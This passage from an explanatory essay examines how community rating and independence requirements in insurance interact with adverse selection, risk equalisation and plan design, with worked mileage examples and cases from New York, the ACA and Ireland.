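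Competition can have a similar effect. If only one insurer adopts the transport tariff, the 400 light drivers in A who pay $450 can find cover elsewhere for about $300. If they all leave, the insurer collects $660,000 in premiums but expects $720,000 in claims, so the tariff no longer balances. It also no longer satisfies independence, because A's average price falls to $400 while B's stays at $420.

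Simon and colleagues expect the same problem with DPForest, because the new prices will attract some customers and put off others, so the classes will no longer have the same mix of men and women. They suggest that a regulator could approve a short list of rating factors for all insurers, who would then apply methods like DPForest to those factors. This would stop insurers from winning customers by using factors that their competitors had given up, although margins would still differ.

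Boonen and colleagues looked for signs of adverse selection by checking the past claims of customers who would pay less under a fairness-adjusted model than under one that only left out sex. These customers tended to be lower risks with a traditional statistical model, which would be good for the insurer, but higher risks with XGBoost. The comparison indicates who would have a reason to switch, but it doesn't measure how many would, because no customers actually moved.

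A regulator that wanted independence in what people pay would therefore have to test final premiums, and keep testing them as customers moved.

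## Community-rated health insurance

In health insurance, some lawmakers have regulated the final premium directly. Community rating requires an insurer to charge its customers the same price for the same plan instead of pricing each person's risk. Healthy people then subsidise sick people, which is usually the purpose of the rule.

Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002), in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, define pure community rating as charging one rate for a given plan, whatever the customer's age, sex or other risk characteristics. New York adopted this rule in 1993 for individuals and small firms, though it still let premiums vary by region and family type. Adjusted community rating also forbids pricing by health but allows pricing by some other factors, usually including age. Connecticut's version in the 1990s also allowed pricing by sex.

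The Affordable Care Act (ACA), the American health reform of 2010, uses adjusted community rating. Since 2014, it has barred insurers selling to individuals and small firms from basing prices on health or sex. Insurers may still vary prices by area, and they may charge older adults up to three times as much as younger ones and smokers up to one and a half times as much as non-smokers.

Community rating usually comes with guaranteed issue, which requires insurers to accept every applicant. Without this requirement, an insurer could quote the common price and reject sick applicants.

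### When a common price satisfies independence

If everyone buys the same plan at the same price, that price is independent of sex, race, health and every other characteristic. Boonen and colleagues give Irish health insurance as an example, because premiums there are uniform within each plan. But customers choose between plans. Suppose a basic plan costs $300 a month and a comprehensive one $500, and 60% of women but only 40% of men choose the comprehensive plan. Women then pay $420 on average and men $380, although neither plan's price depends on sex.

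Location can similarly create price differences between racial groups. If one racial group lives mostly in expensive regions, its members pay more on average even under New York's strict rule. Under the ACA, a group with a younger average age would pay less. The ACA's list prices still satisfy conditional demographic parity for sex and race if one accepts plan, age, area, family type and smoking as legitimate factors.

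According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Five Key Changes to ACA Marketplaces*, 93% of people who buy through the ACA's marketplaces get premium tax credits. The credits are larger for people with lower incomes, so a poorer group may pay less on average for the same plans. Anyone testing for independence therefore has to decide whether to use the price the insurer charges or the price the customer pays.

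### How low-risk customers leave

Adverse selection was Baumann and Loi's main reason for thinking that a private insurer couldn't commit to a single price. In the original mileage example, the flat price of $420 covers the claims if all 1,200 light drivers and 800 heavy drivers buy. But if light drivers will pay at most $390, they all leave, and the insurer has to charge the heavy drivers $600. That is what heavy drivers would pay under risk-based pricing, so they gain nothing, while light drivers lose cover that they would have bought for $300.

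Prices in this shrunken market still satisfy independence, because everyone who buys pays $600. But 80% of group A and 40% of group B have no insurance. A regulator that looked only at premiums would miss this, so it also has to check who is buying.

Customers may also leave in stages, which economists call a death spiral. Suppose half the light drivers will pay up to $390 and the other half up to $450. At $420 only the first half leave, but the average cost of the remaining 1,400 drivers is $471, and a premium that covers this cost drives out the other half too.

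#### The Rothschild and Stiglitz model

In Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's 1976 model, insurers can't tell low-risk customers from high-risk ones, but they can offer policies with different amounts of cover. A single policy for everyone can't last, because a rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower premium. Low-risk customers switch to the rival, while high-risk customers keep the fuller cover. The original policy then loses money because the customers who remain are more expensive to insure.

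If the market reaches an equilibrium, high-risk people buy full cover and low-risk people get only partial cover, each at a price that matches their group's cost. The partial policy has to be poor enough that high-risk people don't want it. If high-risk people are rare, there may be no equilibrium, because low-risk people would prefer a shared policy that a rival insurer could then undercut.

In the mileage example, light drivers expect $300 of losses and would pay $390 to avoid them, so they value the security at $90. Suppose that heavy drivers value it at $225 and that the burden of risk is proportional to the square of the share of losses left uncovered. An insurer could offer light drivers a $100 policy that pays a third of each loss.

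A heavy driver who bought this policy would pay $100 in premium, expect $400 of uncovered losses and bear a risk burden of 4/9 × $225, or $100. The total is $600, the same as the price of full cover, so heavy drivers have no reason to switch. If the policy covered more than a third of losses at the light drivers' rate, heavy drivers would switch to it and it would lose money. The partial policy costs light drivers $340 in total, which is less than the $390 cost of having no insurance but more than full cover at $300.

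| Arrangement | Light drivers pay | Heavy drivers pay | Average, A | Average, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based pricing | $300 | $600 | $360 | $480 |
| Flat price, everyone buys | $420 | $420 | $420 | $420 |
| Flat price, light drivers leave | No cover | $600 | $600 (buyers only) | $600 (buyers only) |
| Full and partial policies | $100 for a third of the cover | $600 | $200 | $400 |

In the last row, each policy has one price for everybody, as community rating requires, but the groups' average premiums differ by $200, compared with $120 under risk-based pricing. Part of the $200 difference arises because most of A's drivers buy less cover. Community rating can therefore move prices further from independence if insurers are free to design plans for different kinds of customer.

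Buchmueller and DiNardo use the model to argue that community rating needn't reduce the number of people with insurance, because low-risk people may buy less coverage rather than drop it. They expect a death spiral across the whole market only if cheaper policies aren't available, for example because the law sets minimum benefits, or if young people would rather rely on free emergency care.

#### When losing some customers may be acceptable

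The actuary Guy Thomas argues that insurance markets should be judged by how much of the total expected losses they cover, which he calls loss coverage, rather than by how many customers they have. Insurance exists to pay for losses, so a market that covers fewer people but more of the expected losses may work better.

Suppose 60% of light drivers and 60% of heavy drivers buy insurance at risk-based prices. The insurer then covers 1,200 people with expected losses of $504,000. Under a flat price of $450, take-up falls to 48% among light drivers and rises to 72% among heavy drivers, so 576 of each buy insurance. The number of customers falls to 1,152, but the expected losses covered rise to $518,400, and the insurer breaks even.

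This argument is a good reply to the claim that any adverse selection shows community rating has failed. It doesn't justify community rating when all light drivers refuse to pay more than $390, because covered losses then fall from $840,000 to $480,000. Whether the argument works depends on how many high-risk people join for each low-risk person who leaves.

### Keeping low-risk customers in the market

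Requiring people to buy insurance is the most direct way to stop them from leaving the market. In the mileage example, light drivers value cover at $390, so a penalty of a little over $30 for going without it would persuade them to pay $420. The penalty can be smaller than the $120 they overpay because they get some benefit from being insured.

A subsidy can achieve the same result without penalizing anyone. If the government paid $30 towards every policy, all 2,000 drivers would pay $390 and prices would still be independent of mileage. This would cost the government $60,000. Subsidizing only light drivers would cost $36,000, but prices would then depend on mileage again.

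Insurers also have to deal with people who wait until they are ill to buy cover. Open enrolment periods limit this by letting people join only at certain times of year. In an essay for the health policy foundation NIHCM, the economist Anthony Lo Sasso lists other options, including waiting periods for existing conditions and higher premiums for people who join late. Lo Sasso also cites evidence from Massachusetts that some people bought cover when they needed it and then dropped it, even though the state required everyone to have insurance.

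None of these measures stops insurers from competing for healthy customers. Suppose one insurer has 900 light drivers and 100 heavy ones, while another has 300 and 700. The first can break even at $330 and the second needs $510. Risk equalisation corrects this by moving money between them:

transfer per customer = average expected cost of the insurer's customers − average expected cost in the market.

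The first insurer pays $90 per customer into a fund and the second receives $90 per customer from it, so both can charge $420. The regulator still has to estimate risk, and may use age, sex or health to do so even where insurers can't use them to set premiums. Insurers can profit from whatever the estimate leaves out, for example by attracting people who are healthy for their age.

### American states in the 1990s

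New York's 1993 law changed some premiums sharply. Mutual of Omaha raised its rates for single men under 30 by 170%. Across the individual market, 40% of policyholders faced increases of at least 20%, and 18% got reductions of at least 20%. According to Buchmueller and DiNardo, policymakers wanted to help the state's non-profit Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans. These plans already charged community rates and were losing healthy customers to competitors that didn't, so redistribution doesn't seem to have been the law's main aim.

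Enrolment in New York's individual and small-firm markets fell by 2.4% in the two years after the law took effect, but it had fallen by 8.6% in the six months before. Buchmueller and DiNardo therefore compared New York with Pennsylvania, which had no such reform, and Connecticut, which had only adjusted community rating for small firms. They used household survey data for 1987 to 1996, with employees of large firms as a further comparison because the law didn't cover those firms:

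effect = (change in NY small firms − change in NY large firms) − (the same difference in the other states).

For 1991 to 1996, the study's preferred period, the estimated effect on private coverage was almost exactly zero. The standard error was 1.4 percentage points, so the estimate is consistent with a fall of two or three points. The insured population grew older, as critics of the law had pointed out, but the insured populations of the other two states aged in much the same way.

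The type of cover did change. Among small firms that provided insurance, the share offering a health maintenance organisation (HMO), a cheaper plan that restricts the choice of doctors, rose by about 23 percentage points more in New York than in the other states. This fits the Rothschild and Stiglitz model if an HMO counts as less cover, which is debatable because HMOs also tend to leave patients with smaller bills.

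#### A larger effect on families

Clemens (2014), in *Regulatory Redistribution in the Market for Health Insurance*, found a much worse result in New York, Maine and Vermont, which introduced strict community rating in 1993. The study examined families with children and at least one full-time worker. By 1996 and 1997, private coverage among those who relied on the individual and small-firm markets had fallen by about 9.5 percentage points relative to similar families in other states. The uninsured share rose from 16% to 29% by 1997, then fell to 17% by 2006.

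Clemens attributes the disagreement with earlier research mainly to timing. Coverage kept falling for several years, so an average over the whole post-reform period understates how far it fell. The choice to study families with children may matter too. New York supplied about three-quarters of the observations from the three states, so the result depends heavily on that state. But coverage through large firms in the same states didn't fall in the same way, so a general economic downturn is an unlikely explanation for the decline.

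The recovery came as the three states expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Between 1999 and 2006, Medicaid coverage rose by about 25 percentage points among low-income adults in poorer health and by 12 among healthier ones. Clemens argues that this lowered average costs in the private market and drew other people back into it.

In the paper's invented example, 67% of people buy insurance at risk-based prices, but only 3% do under community rating. If a public programme covers everyone in the costliest group, private coverage rises to 52%. Real-world estimates of this recovery are imprecise, but the mechanism is plausible, and it shifts part of the cost of the subsidy from healthy customers to taxpayers.

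#### Who left and who joined

Lo Sasso and Ithai Lurie looked at individual policies in all the states that adopted community rating during the 1990s. People in excellent health became 22% less likely to have such a policy, and young unmarried men in excellent health became 54% to 59% less likely. People in poor health became 34% to 49% more likely to have one, so total enrollment in individual policies hardly changed.

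Sicker people replaced healthier ones, but Lo Sasso and Lurie found no significant rise in the overall share of high-risk people with insurance. Many of those who joined may have moved from other kinds of cover, so the shift may not have improved loss coverage.

Kentucky and New Hampshire later abandoned community rating. New York still has it and forbids pricing by age for small firms, but some employers avoid these rules. The Fiscal Policy Institute (2025) reports that firms with younger, healthier workers can leave the community-rated market by funding their own plans or by joining a larger group through a company that manages staff for many employers. They then pay closer to what their own workers' care costs, and premiums rise for the firms left behind.

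### The Affordable Care Act

The ACA originally combined all the supports described above. It required most people to have insurance or pay a tax penalty, subsidised premiums, limited enrolment to certain periods and moved money between insurers according to risk. Congress cut the penalty to zero starting in 2019. A few states, including California and Massachusetts, have their own penalties.

The market didn't collapse without the federal penalty. According to KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026), enrolment in 2026 fell for the first time in seven years. The market's survival doesn't prove that the penalty was useless, because Congress made the subsidies more generous from 2021, and cheaper insurance may have kept people enrolled who would otherwise have stayed only to avoid the penalty.

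The design of the subsidies also helps to prevent a death spiral. The government sets a household's contribution based on its income and provides a credit for the rest of the premium for a benchmark plan. If a household's contribution is $200 a month and the benchmark premium is $500, the credit is $300. If sicker customers push the premium up to $550, the credit rises to $350 and the household still pays $200. Only people without a subsidy pay the increase themselves.

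#### What happened when the enhanced subsidies ended

The enhanced credits expired at the end of 2025, and people with incomes above four times the poverty level ($62,600 for a single person) lost their subsidies altogether. KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026) reports that enrolment fell from 22.1 million in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026. Keeping the same plan would have cost the average subsidised customer 114% more. Customers' actual payments rose by 58%, partly because many moved to "bronze" plans, which have lower premiums but higher deductibles (the amounts patients pay before the insurer contributes). The average deductible rose by 37%.

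The move to bronze plans resembles the partial cover in the Rothschild and Stiglitz model, although here people of all risks faced higher costs. Healthier people also appear to have been more likely to leave. KFF's *In Preliminary Rate Filings, ACA Marketplace Insurers Largely Propose Double-Digit Premium Increase* (2026) finds that insurers blamed a sicker mix of customers for about four percentage points of premium growth in 2026, and expected another four in 2027. One Vermont insurer put the extra claims at $48 per member per month, according to Becker's *5 insights from payers' 2027 ACA rate filings so far*.

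Four points is a small part of the median increase for 2026, which was 20% according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Insurers Are Proposing a Median Premium Increase of About 15%* (2026). Insurers cited the rising cost of medical care as another major cause. Adverse selection therefore seems real but gradual so far. These figures are insurers' own estimates, which they use to justify higher prices, so claims data would be better.

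New Mexico fully replaced the lost credits with state money, and its enrolment grew by 14%. Enrolment fell by about 32% in Ohio and Oklahoma. The states differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that subsidies do a lot to keep people insured. The Trump administration attributes the national decline to its efforts against fraudulent enrolment, which may explain some of it.

Premiums will rise by a further 13% on average in 2027, according to ABC News' *What to know about the Affordable Care Act's open enrollment period* (2026). Insurers still cannot base prices on sex or health, so a woman and a man of the same age and smoking status are charged the same higher premium for the same plan in the same area.

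### Ireland

Private health insurance is voluntary in Ireland, where residents can also use the public health system. The Irish Examiner's *Less than half of population pays for health insurance* reports that 2.55 million people, about 46% of the population, had private cover at the end of 2025. Insurers must charge all customers the same price for the same cover regardless of age, sex or health, although people who first buy insurance at 35 or older pay a surcharge.

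Ireland relies heavily on risk equalisation. Insurers pay a stamp duty on each policy into a fund, then claim credits from it for older and sicker customers (Oireachtas Library & Research Service, *Bill Digest*, 2025). Some credits depend on age and sex, and others on how much healthcare a customer uses. From April 2026, the duty is €517 for an adult on an "advanced" plan and €103 for an adult on a more limited one, according to the market's regulator, the Health Insurance Authority (2025). An adult who moves from an advanced plan to a limited one therefore reduces the contribution to the fund by €414.

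Suppose the market has equal numbers of younger and older adults, all on advanced plans. Younger adults cost their insurers €700 a year in claims and older adults €3,100. The duty is €517 per adult, which raises €1,034 for each older customer. If the fund pays all of this out as credits for older customers, a younger customer costs the insurer €1,217 after duty and an older one €2,583 after duty and credit. The difference falls from €2,400 to €1,366, so insurers have less reason to avoid older people but would still prefer younger ones.

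Larger credits would narrow the difference further. But the Health Insurance Authority's *Consultation on assumptions for Risk Equalisation Credits* (2026), which concerns the credits from April 2027, notes that the regulator must also avoid overcompensating insurers and keep the market sustainable and competitive. Credits for hospital use also give insurers less reason to prevent unnecessary stays, because insurers recover part of the cost of each one.

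Insurers can also sort customers by how they design plans. In *Health Insurance Customers Paying More for Less Cover, Report Finds*, Cox (2026) reports the regulator's finding that insurers appear to be cutting orthopaedic cover, such as hip and knee replacements, from plans that older people often hold. Average premiums rose by 10.6% in 2025 even as many plans covered less. An older customer who wants full cover for a new hip may now have to buy a more expensive plan. A 30-year-old would pay the same price for that plan, but few people that age need it.
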